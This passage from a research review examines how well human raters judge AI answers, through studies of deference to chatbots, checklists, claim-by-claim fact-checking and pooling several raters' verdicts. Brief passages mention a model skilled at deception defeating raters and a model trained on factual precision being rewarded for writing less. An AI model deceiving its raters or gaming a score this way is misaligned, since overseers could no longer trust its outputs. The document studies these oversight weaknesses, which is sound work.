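The participants' labels were therefore less accurate than blanket approval but more informative. But the 72 successes overstate their ability to catch mistakes. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another six, participants had learned nothing useful and were apparently lucky. In 40 cases, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, participants exposed a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from what the chatbot told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions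 would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they began the conversation. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the others, and were more often right when that answer was wrong. This benefit appeared in an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly in the planned tests (73% with the arguments and 69% without). The arguments made participants' probability estimates less accurate. Offering a £6 bonus for effective questioning had no significant effect on accuracy or deference.

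### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who conversed with a model outperformed both people and models working alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they found that participants sent more messages when they answered incorrectly (5.60 on average) than when they answered correctly (4.52). In a second data set from the same researchers, the averages were 5.80 and 3.61.

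One explanation is that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. For example, if a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, the pair will score 30% + 70% × 70% = 79%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they will score 96.5%. The advantage over the model alone falls from 9 percentage points to 1.5, and it disappears if the model correctly answers every question that the person can.

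The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation. People probably ask more questions when a problem is hard, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. People still did better with the model than either did alone, so selective deference may not fully explain Bowman and colleagues' result.

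Evidence from other tasks suggests that people working with a stronger AI system often do no better than the system alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI system, but not when the system was better.

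### Research after seeing the model's answer

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study could not check outside sources. For the second, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each the same 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, read an answer and explanation from gpt-4-0613, a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. As in the first study, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually right.

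Half the participants also received six suggested research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the suggestions did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer and had revised instructions, the two groups did not differ significantly. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions for the model's wrong answers would help a non-expert.

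Participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. Over the whole task, their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so correctness did have some effect on their judgment. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise for wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. For instance, participants who confirmed one claim in the model's explanation may have trusted its conclusion more, even though the mistake was elsewhere.

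Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. The questions that the model got wrong might have misled even people who searched with an open mind. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare participants with a large, randomly chosen group who searched without seeing the model's answer. The study recruited ten people to work without AI, but they were not part of the randomised trial.

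Those ten people averaged 73%, almost the same as the people who saw the model's answers. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 in the larger group without research suggestions. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50.0% and 58.3%. If everyone in the main study had always accepted the model's answer, they would all have scored 75%. The narrow spread around 74% suggests that seeing the same answers led participants to make many of the same mistakes.

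This similarity has a drawback that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time answers each question before seeing the model's answer, and their errors are independent of the model's. They will agree with the model on 61.5% of questions, and the model will be right on 89% of those. When they disagree, the model will be right only 53% of the time. A developer could use this difference to decide which answers to trust and which to check again. Someone who reads the model's answer first might have the same overall accuracy, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the model's answer may have caused it.

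Raters' errors won't be fully independent of the model's, since people and models can pick up the same misconceptions from the web. Asking raters for their own answer first should still preserve more information, at least for questions with short answers, but it is less practical for a long response with dozens of claims.

Recchia and colleagues told every participant that the model was usually right, so their studies can't show how much people would have deferred without that information. The models they used are now more than three years old. A rater judging a current model has better reason to trust it and may expect a particular answer before seeing it. For example, a person checking whether a model is being honest can guess that it will say it is honest. Recchia and colleagues warn that such expectations could bias raters even when the developer hides the model's answer.

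## What checklists, training and claim-by-claim checking achieve

A single label of "right" doesn't show whether the rater checked every sentence or only the first. A checklist replaces it with several narrower judgments, such as whether the dates match a source and whether each cited page supports its claim. It reminds the rater to look at parts of the answer they might otherwise skip, and a blank item shows that they skipped one anyway. A checklist can also help readers notice what a text leaves out. For example, a clinical trial report may never explain how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and a reader is more likely to notice this if the checklist has an item for it.

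Whether a checklist helps depends on why the rater would otherwise miss the error. Anyone with a calculator could have caught the impossible percentage in the stem-cell paper, so a checklist item to compare percentages with the number of patients might have helped many of its readers. The non-experts who failed GPQA's chemistry questions lacked knowledge, and a reminder to check the chemistry would not have supplied it. Likewise, giving a dose its own line on a form doesn't help a rater who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. The completed form may even make the label look better supported than it is.

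### Checklists in medical journals

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) compared a checklist with added expertise in one trial. The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* sent each manuscript to two clinical reviewers. For a random half of the manuscripts, the reviewers also received a reporting guideline, which lists the details that a paper of a given type should include. Independently, half of the manuscripts also went to a statistical reviewer. Two evaluators who didn't know which treatment each manuscript had received scored the original and revised versions on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180.

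Across 115 manuscripts, scores improved by 5.5 points more when the journal added a statistical reviewer (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Sending reviewers the guideline added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which was not significant. Even the statistical reviewer's effect was modest compared with the standard deviation of 19 points among the submitted manuscripts. The journal enclosed the guideline with a letter but did not ask reviewers whether they had used it. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a checklist, which may be much smaller than the effect of completing one.

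Asking reviewers more directly did little better. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with medical journals. In the first, editors emailed reviewers ten important and often neglected items from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reports of randomised trials, and asked them to check each one. The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of these items, compared with 66.6% when reviewers received no email. The second trial used a similar list for trial protocols and found 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it, and neither trial's difference was significant.

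Speich and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may have been unwilling to take on another task, or may not have noticed the email. Reviewers may also have raised the missing items and the authors ignored them. Because the trials measured only the published articles, we can't tell which of these explanations is right.

The result was different when one person had the job of applying the list. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at *BMJ Open* in which a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight of its items in each manuscript and wrote specific requests to the authors. The revised manuscripts adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than those that went through ordinary review (0.31 to 2.58). The work took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The trial had only 24 manuscripts,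 and the researchers had to impute final scores for six that the journal rejected. *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies* mentions an earlier randomised trial in which an additional review for missing guideline items also improved the manuscripts.

The 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that checklists had no clear effect on manuscript quality (0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61). This estimate combines Cobo and colleagues' trial, where reviewers could ignore the guideline, with a later one in which a senior statistician reviewed the manuscripts, so it may not describe either method well. Adding a statistical reviewer had a clearer effect (0.58, from 0.19 to 0.98), but all of these trials took place at *Medicina Clínica*.

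Developers can require raters to answer every checklist item before they submit a label, which a journal with unpaid reviewers can't easily do. This should make a checklist more effective than an enclosed guideline. But the journal trials measured whether papers reported their methods fully, which doesn't show whether reviewers caught errors, because a paper can fully describe a bad method.

### Training

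Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten mostly small randomised trials published up to April 2022. It concludes that emails reminding reviewers of checklist items probably have little or no effect on completeness of reporting. This conclusion is based on 421 manuscripts, the same number as in Speich and colleagues' two trials, so it should not count as separate evidence.

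The review also finds that training may slightly improve error detection, but this finding comes only from the *BMJ* experiment described earlier, and Cochrane rates its certainty as low. Training had little or no effect on how others rated the quality of peer reviews. The 2016 meta-analysis, which covered workshops, mentoring and individual feedback tried by editors, had the same result.

The two trials that tested whether training makes grant reviewers agree more found no clear improvement. One used a video course and the other used individual feedback on scoring. They had only 75 and 41 participants, so training might still help.

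A rater's training can be narrower than a reviewer's. For example, the linguistics students only had to learn to apply five labels, which is easier than learning to appraise a clinical trial. No untrained group did the same task, so we don't know how much their training helped. Developers could find out by giving trained and untrained raters claims with known answers and measuring how often each group accepts false claims and rejects true ones. Both error rates matter because the *BMJ*'s training also made reviewers more inclined to reject papers.

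### Choosing the questions

Checklists can reduce disagreement by making reviewers look at the same things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, estimated that one reviewer at the 2021 NeurIPS conference raised only about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. But a shared list may also lead every reviewer to neglect whatever it omits. Liu and colleagues express this trade-off as

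expected squared error = (variance between reviewers ÷ number of reviewers) + (shared bias)²

A checklist helps only if it reduces the error from variance by more than it increases the error from shared bias. It is most useful when there are few reviewers, because adding reviewers reduces variance but leaves shared bias unchanged.

To build a checklist, Liu and colleagues had AI models split past reviews into criticisms, keep only those a reader could settle from the paper, and group similar ones into questions. A very broad question, such as whether a paper makes adequate comparisons with earlier methods, applies to almost any paper, while a very narrow one, such as whether it reports results on a particular data set, rarely comes up again.

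The researchers therefore measured how often two reviewers of the same paper raised the same item, and subtracted the rate for reviewers of different papers. For the NeurIPS reviews, the difference was largest with 100 questions (10.2 percentage points), almost as large with 50 (9.8), and only 1.8 with 6,000.

Twenty people then ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers. For one set, they received the 100-item checklist, which a model had already filled in. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, which is close to chance, and 22% with it. The conference's own order counted as correct, but it is a doubtful reference because NeurIPS committees often disagree. Because the model had answered the questions, participants could have ranked the papers by counting the faults it listed. Most of Liu and colleagues' other evidence comes from simulations in which AI models acted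 as reviewers, so people working through such a list themselves may not do as well.

Filling in a checklist can require judgement too. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three AI models the same 20 trial reports and 37 CONSORT items. On average, ChatGPT-4o scored the reports as 80.8% compliant, Gemini 2.5 Flash as 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as 54.7%. Weighted kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

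The models agreed almost completely on whether a report stated its background and objectives. They differed most on items such as whether it explained why the trial had ended. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which two trained people agreed completely on explicit items but had a kappa of 0.53 on whether researchers had properly concealed the assignment of patients. Raters whose checklist asks whether an answer is "adequately supported" will still need examples of what counts as adequate.

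### Splitting an answer into claims

For model answers, the closest equivalent to a checklist is a list of the answer's claims, which the rater checks one by one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *FActScore*, using short biographies written by AI models. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would often be wrong for some of its facts.

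In the human version of FActScore, an AI model drafts a list of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and a person corrects the list. Another person removes irrelevant facts and checks the rest against Wikipedia. The score is then

factual precision = supported facts ÷ all facts checked

An automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge whether they support each fact. SAFE, a later system, uses Google Search instead. It splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of a book. It then discards irrelevant facts, runs five searches by default for each remaining fact, and judges whether the results support it.

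Suppose a model writes, "Elin Marsh was a Welsh botanist born in 1902. She illustrated *Orchids of the Coast*. It won a national book prize in 1951." Marsh and her book are invented. Her encyclopedia page gives her birth year as 1912 and doesn't mention the prize, but the prize's website lists the book as a winner.

| Fact | Verdict from the encyclopedia page (FActScore) | Verdict from a web search (SAFE) |
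|---|---|---|
| Marsh was Welsh | Supported | Supported |
| Marsh was a botanist | Supported | Supported |
| Marsh was born in 1902 | Not supported | Not supported |
| Marsh illustrated *Orchids of the Coast* | Supported | Supported |
| *Orchids of the Coast* won a national book prize in 1951 | Not supported | Supported |
| Factual precision | 60% | 80% |

Both methods find the wrong date, which a rater giving one verdict on the whole answer might have overlooked. But checking against a single page also leads to the rejection of a true statement about the prize. Min and colleagues accept this limitation and label each fact as supported or unsupported by a chosen source, not as true or false. They examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and classed three as annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the Wikipedia page of the person described.

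Small error rates add up when a developer combines the separate verdicts into one label for the answer. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of true facts and these errors are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one fact in an entirely correct biography is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Claim-by-claim labels are therefore more useful if the developer keeps them separate, or at least rechecks rejected claims before rejecting the answer.

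### How accurate claim-by-claim verdicts are

Min and colleagues had two freelancers independently label a tenth of their data. The freelancers agreed on 88–96% of facts, depending on which model had written the biography. This is much higher than most agreement rates for whole answers, but the freelancers used the same source, and biographies mostly consist of plain facts such as dates and jobs. Labelling cost about $4 per biography.

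When Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, they compared its verdicts with crowd workers' labels for 16,011 facts from Min and colleagues' data. The two agreed on 72% of the facts. The researchers then judged 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full internet access, and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample was representative, the crowd's labels were wrong for at least 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute) and SAFE's for at least 7%. The comparison favoured SAFE because the crowd workers had checked only Wikipedia. The researchers also had an interest in the result, and they could not detect errors that SAFE and the crowd shared because they did not judge a sample of the facts on which the two agreed.

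A newer comparison, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), gave people the same access to evidence as the software. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.77. SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84% of facts, and FActScore's automated version matched it on 70%. The researchers' own system, BAFE, reached 89%. It checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for anything it can't confirm there. BAFE took 7 minutes per response, compared with 29 for SAFE. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the results led it to wrong verdicts.

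FActScore's 70% can be consistent with Min and colleagues' report that their automated version estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. Zhao and colleagues used a different reference, which explains part of the gap. An average can also be accurate when many individual labels are wrong, if false approvals and false rejections cancel out. A developer can therefore use such a system to compare models even if its labels are too unreliable for training.

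Mistakes can also arise when claims are extracted from a text, before anyone checks them. For *VERISCORE* (2024), three experienced annotators compared the claims that SAFE extracted from a text with those from a newer method. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons, 19 of them hesitantly. The researchers were testing their own method, and the annotators judged the lists of claims, not the final verdicts. Still, a rater who receives a badly worded or incomplete list may judge every item correctly and miss an error in the original text.

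In *DeepFact* (2026), by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, specialists with PhD-level training struggled to judge text accurately even one sentence at a time. Each specialist checked sentences from AI-written research reports in a field where they had published. The researchers mixed in test sentences with known answers, four unsupported for every supported one, and warned the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

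Someone who rejected every hidden sentence would have scored 80%, so the specialists evidently accepted many that were wrong. If "inconclusive" counted as a rejection, their false approval rate was between 24% and 49%, depending on how many supported sentences they recognised. This is close to the rate for non-experts judging subtle errors in general-knowledge answers, but the specialists had a much harder task. A single claim in such a report can take hours to verify, and some planted errors were a missing qualification or a reversed cause and effect.

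The same specialists did much better when AI checkers challenged a recorded verdict and gave evidence for a different one. Accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 90.9% over four rounds of deciding these disputes. Part of the gain may have come from reviewing difficult sentences a second time.

### What to show the rater

Most raters don't have hours for each claim, so developers may want to give them material that speeds up checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds with 162 Americans recruited through Prolific, who judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group received the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third an explanation by a language model. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

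Irons and colleagues report each group's accuracy and how often it accepted answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures determine both error rates. The table's last column shows how accurate the same raters would be if only 10% were wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per correct verdict | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy with 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
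| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 89% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 92% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but raters with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as raters with the article. If wrong answers were rarer, raters with explanations would produce the most accurate labels overall while still accepting most of the wrong answers. They were also just as confident in their verdicts as the other raters.

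The retrieved paragraphs saved time without increasing false approvals, but they led raters to reject more correct answers. A few paragraphs may not contain all the evidence for a list or a summary, and raters seem to have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject. For lists and summaries, raters with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. For simple answers, such as a location, the three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

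The explanations were an unfavourable test of model assistance, because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway, but one that was free to disagree might have misled participants less. The results for the other aids may be optimistic, because the researchers excluded data from participants who didn't open the material. In ordinary use many people never open a source, as Kim and colleagues found.

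Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with real Gemini answers. They built an AI fact-checker and tried ten ways of showing its output to raters. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, showing only search results and quoted evidence helped raters when it was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When raters also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much.

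As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the aids that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid only on new raters could therefore overestimate its long-term value.

### What splitting leaves out

FActScore measures the share of stated facts that are supported, so it doesn't penalise omissions. A biography that gives only a person's nationality and profession can score 100%. Zhao and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the requested length rose from 100 words to 500, even though the longer biographies contained many more correct facts. A developer who trained a model on this score alone would reward it for writing less.

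The formula also gives every fact the same weight. A wrong year of birth lowers the score as much as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, and a model can raise its score by adding trivial facts that are easy to get right. Raters can correct for this by marking how serious each error is, but that brings back some of the disagreement that splitting was meant to avoid.

True claims can also create a false impression together. Suppose the biography of Marsh continues: "After a dispute over plagiarism, she left the university in 1938." There was a dispute, and she did leave that year, so a rater who checks the two facts separately will approve both. But most readers would conclude that Marsh was the plagiarist, when another botanist had copied her work. The rater doesn't check that conclusion because neither item on the list contains it.

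Huang and colleagues found errors of this kind in a pilot study of AI-written research reports, where models merged separate facts into a misleading claim or dropped an important qualification. They therefore keep each sentence whole, judge it in the context of the full report, and reject it if any part is unsupported. This preserves more of the meaning, but a rater has to check more at once.

Raters could instead check each claim first and then answer a question about the whole text, such as whether it would mislead someone who trusted it. A careful non-expert who already has the evidence at hand might notice the false impression about Marsh. Omissions are harder to catch because the rater has to know what a good answer would have included. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, every claim in it may be true, and a layperson may have no reason to search for what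 is missing.

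## What several raters achieve that one cannot

Developers can also collect several raters' verdicts on the same answer and combine them. This tends to cancel out mistakes that vary from rater to rater, such as a misread sentence or a careless click, but not mistakes that the raters share.

### Averaging scores

For scores on a scale, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average:

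reliability of the average of n judges = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge, such as an intraclass correlation. The formula assumes that the judges are interchangeable and make independent errors, so averaging n judgments divides the error variance by n and leaves the differences between items unchanged. Bornmann and colleagues found a reliability of about 0.34 for single journal reviewers. The formula gives about 0.61 for the average of three such reviewers, 0.72 for five and 0.84 for ten. Reaching 0.90 would take 18 reviewers.

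Real ratings follow the Spearman–Brown formula closely when judges work separately. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that two first-round reviews of the same ICLR 2023 paper correlated at 0.245. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.394 between averages of two reviews. The actual correlation, on papers with four reviews, was 0.388.

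A reliable average can still be wrong, because averaging preserves any bias that the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

### More reviewers at ICLR

In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues analyzed the ratings that ICLR reviewers gave before discussion. Between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458, and the estimated correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Scores from after the discussion, which Huang used, showed no such trend up to 2025.

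Up to 2025, while the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell proportionally much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, so the same amount of disagreement among reviewers obscured more of the difference between papers.

The researchers then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. With 3.09 reviews per paper, as in 2027, 58.5% of the accepted papers were in the top 32% by quality. Raising the number of reviews per paper to 3.9 increased this share only to 60.8%, and would require about 33,000 more reviews, or some 50 years of full-time work. The gain is small because the reliability of the average rating, by the Spearman–Brown formula, rises only from 0.42 to 0.48.

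A finer rating scale would have helped slightly more, because the four levels on the 2027 form left many papers tied near the cutoff. With continuous scores and no extra reviews, 61.7% of the accepted papers would have belonged on the list. On the four-level scale, even reviewers who made no errors would have reached only 77.5%. A yes-or-no correctness label is even coarser, so developers who pool several raters may benefit from asking each for a probability.

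Discussion can raise agreement without improving the decision. After authors reply to reviews, ICLR reviewers who rated a paper well below the others often raise their ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues applied similar changes to simulated reviews, using only the initial scores. With the 2025 data, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that should have been accepted fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The 2024 data gave a similar result.

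Real discussions may do better, because an author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

All these figures for accepted papers are model estimates, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. In the model, "quality" means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, including shared tastes and mistakes.

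### Majority votes

For right-or-wrong labels, the simplest way to pool verdicts is a majority vote. If five raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five raters judge an answer independently and each is 70% accurate, their majority verdict is correct about 84% of the time. If each rater is right less than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often than a single rater.

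An average accuracy of 70% can hide items on which most raters are wrong. If one fifth of the items are misleading, and each rater is right on 25% of those and 81.25% of the rest, each rater's overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five raters is then right on about 10% of the misleading items and 95% of the others, or 78% in total.

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, all items equally hard | Majority accuracy, one fifth of items misleading |
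|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

In the second case, accuracy levels off at 80%, because a large crowd gets almost every misleading item wrong. The raters also appear more reliable, because two of them agree on 68% of items, compared with 58% in the first case, where all items are equally hard. Yet when five raters agree, their verdict is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with only 1.4% in the first case.

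Unanimity is better evidence that raters are right when they understand what they are judging. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether TikTok content was hostile to immigrants, and an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their verdicts. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous, and with the majority on 71.8% of the rest. Most people can recognise hostility without special training, so this result may not apply to specialist claims, such as those about drug interactions.

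### How many rejections should count

A developer can combine ratings by rules other than majority vote. When participants in Nahar and colleagues' study saw no warning, they called 25.3% of subtly false answers inaccurate, and 8.6% of genuine ones. The table shows how well five such raters would do under different rules if their errors were independent and all answers of the same kind were equally hard to judge. It counts "unsure" as approval.

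| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone rejects it | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| At least three of five reject it | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| At least two of five reject it | 37.4% | 6.2% |
| At least one of five rejects it | 76.7% | 36.2% |

A majority vote among the five raters would catch fewer than half as many errors as one rater would. Yet if 10% of the answers were wrong, it would produce the most accurate labels in the table (90.6%), because it would reject almost no right answers. Rejecting an answer when at least two of the five object would catch more errors than one rater would and reject fewer right answers. Errors that raters share would make the real gains smaller, so a developer should test the rules on answers whose correctness is known before choosing one.

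### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. If the raters' errors are independent and a developer knows each rater's accuracy, the developer should weight each vote by the logarithm of that rater's odds of being right. A rater who is 90% accurate has odds of 9 to 1. Five raters who are each 60% accurate and all agree have combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the more accurate rater should prevail even against all five.

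Developers often don't know how accurate their raters are. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates accuracy from the labels themselves. It gives each rater a table of error probabilities, as *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) explains. For correctness labels, the table contains the rater's false approval and false rejection rates. A common version of the procedure has four steps:

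1. Use majority votes as provisional answers.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Comparing raters' labels with one another can identify people who click at random or approve everything. But this method has no outside source of truth, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method's measure of reliability as "a popularity contest for labels". The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes.

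Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree with each other can fail when they share errors. Suppose four laypeople and a chemist label answers about chemistry, and the laypeople keep accepting the same misconceptions. Because the chemist disagrees with the majority on these answers, the method may rate the chemist as the least accurate and give less weight to the only correct votes. Developers can reduce this risk by measuring raters' accuracy on questions with known answers, provided that these questions cover the kinds of mistakes laypeople share.

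### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Several research teams have compared how crowds of laypeople and professionals judge the accuracy of news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full, while 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone.

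Two fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 on average. The average rating of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation between fact-checkers.

This comparison favours the crowd, because the average rating of three fact-checkers is less noisy than the rating of one. If fact-checkers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a fourth would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. By that standard, 22 laypeople came close to one professional but did not surpass them, which is still impressive given that they spent about 36 seconds on each article. Allen and colleagues note that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

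The crowd did worse on harder articles. With 26 raters, it could tell true articles from others with 82.6% accuracy on articles where all three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74.2% on those where they had not.

A second team, at New York University, reached a less favourable conclusion. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes their experiment with Godel and other colleagues, in which about 90 Americans rated each of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. The most common verdict in crowds of up to 25 people matched that of the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%, and the best machine-learning method for combining votes reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same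 articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest several reasons for the difference. Some of Allen and colleagues' articles came from mainstream publishers, and many were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Their participants also saw only the headline and opening sentence, while the New York team's participants received the full article. Sanderson and Tucker also point out that writers of false stories are trying to deceive readers, so many readers are more likely to make the same mistake.

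### Searching separately or sharing evidence

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues used 368 articles from both teams' collections. They randomly assigned people to rate how misleading articles were after only opening the article, after searching for evidence themselves, or after reviewing links the searchers had found. Each article received 54 ratings per condition. Four journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles.

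The researchers measured how well a crowd's average rating predicted one journalist's rating. Two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65 on average, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73. In the table, a crowd "matches" one or three journalists if it predicts another journalist's ratings as well as they do. The estimate for an unlimited crowd is one rater's correlation with a journalist divided by the square root of the correlation between two raters. This assumes that raters' errors are independent.

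| What raters did | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of one rater with a journalist | Estimate for an unlimited crowd | Raters needed to match one journalist | Raters needed to match three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 8 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 4 | 16 |
| Reviewed others' links | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 4 | More than 54 |

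Raters who reviewed the same links agreed with one another most, but large crowds of them predicted journalists' ratings less well than large crowds of raters who had each searched on their own. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same mistakes. A developer who gives all raters the same search results could therefore see agreement rise while the benefit of adding raters falls.

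The advantage of searching may partly reflect who completed the task. More people dropped out or failed the instructions quiz when they had to search, so the remaining raters may have been more diligent. The result is compatible with Aslett and colleagues' seemingly conflicting finding that searching increased belief in false news, because Resnick and colleagues measured correlation across all the articles, which can improve even if raters believe more of the false ones.

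Resnick and colleagues explain the crowd's performance with a simple model:

judgement = truth + error shared by the group + individual error

Averaging removes only the errors particular to each rater. The average ratings of two random crowds of 18 people who had searched correlated at 0.94, but such a crowd's average correlated with a single journalist's ratings at only 0.74. Much of that gap comes from the journalist's individual error, and correcting for it suggests that the lay and professional consensus would correlate at about 0.95. Laypeople therefore seem to have few shared errors on news that journalists don't also have. Errors that both groups make would not lower the 0.95 correlation.

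### Why specialist answers may be different

Martel and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, argue that non-experts' biases and errors tend to cancel out in many contexts. News is a favourable case because most adults know something about politics and public life, and partisan mistakes often run in opposite directions. Allen and colleagues balanced their crowds politically to avoid accusations of bias, but they also thought partisan biases would probably cancel out in such crowds.

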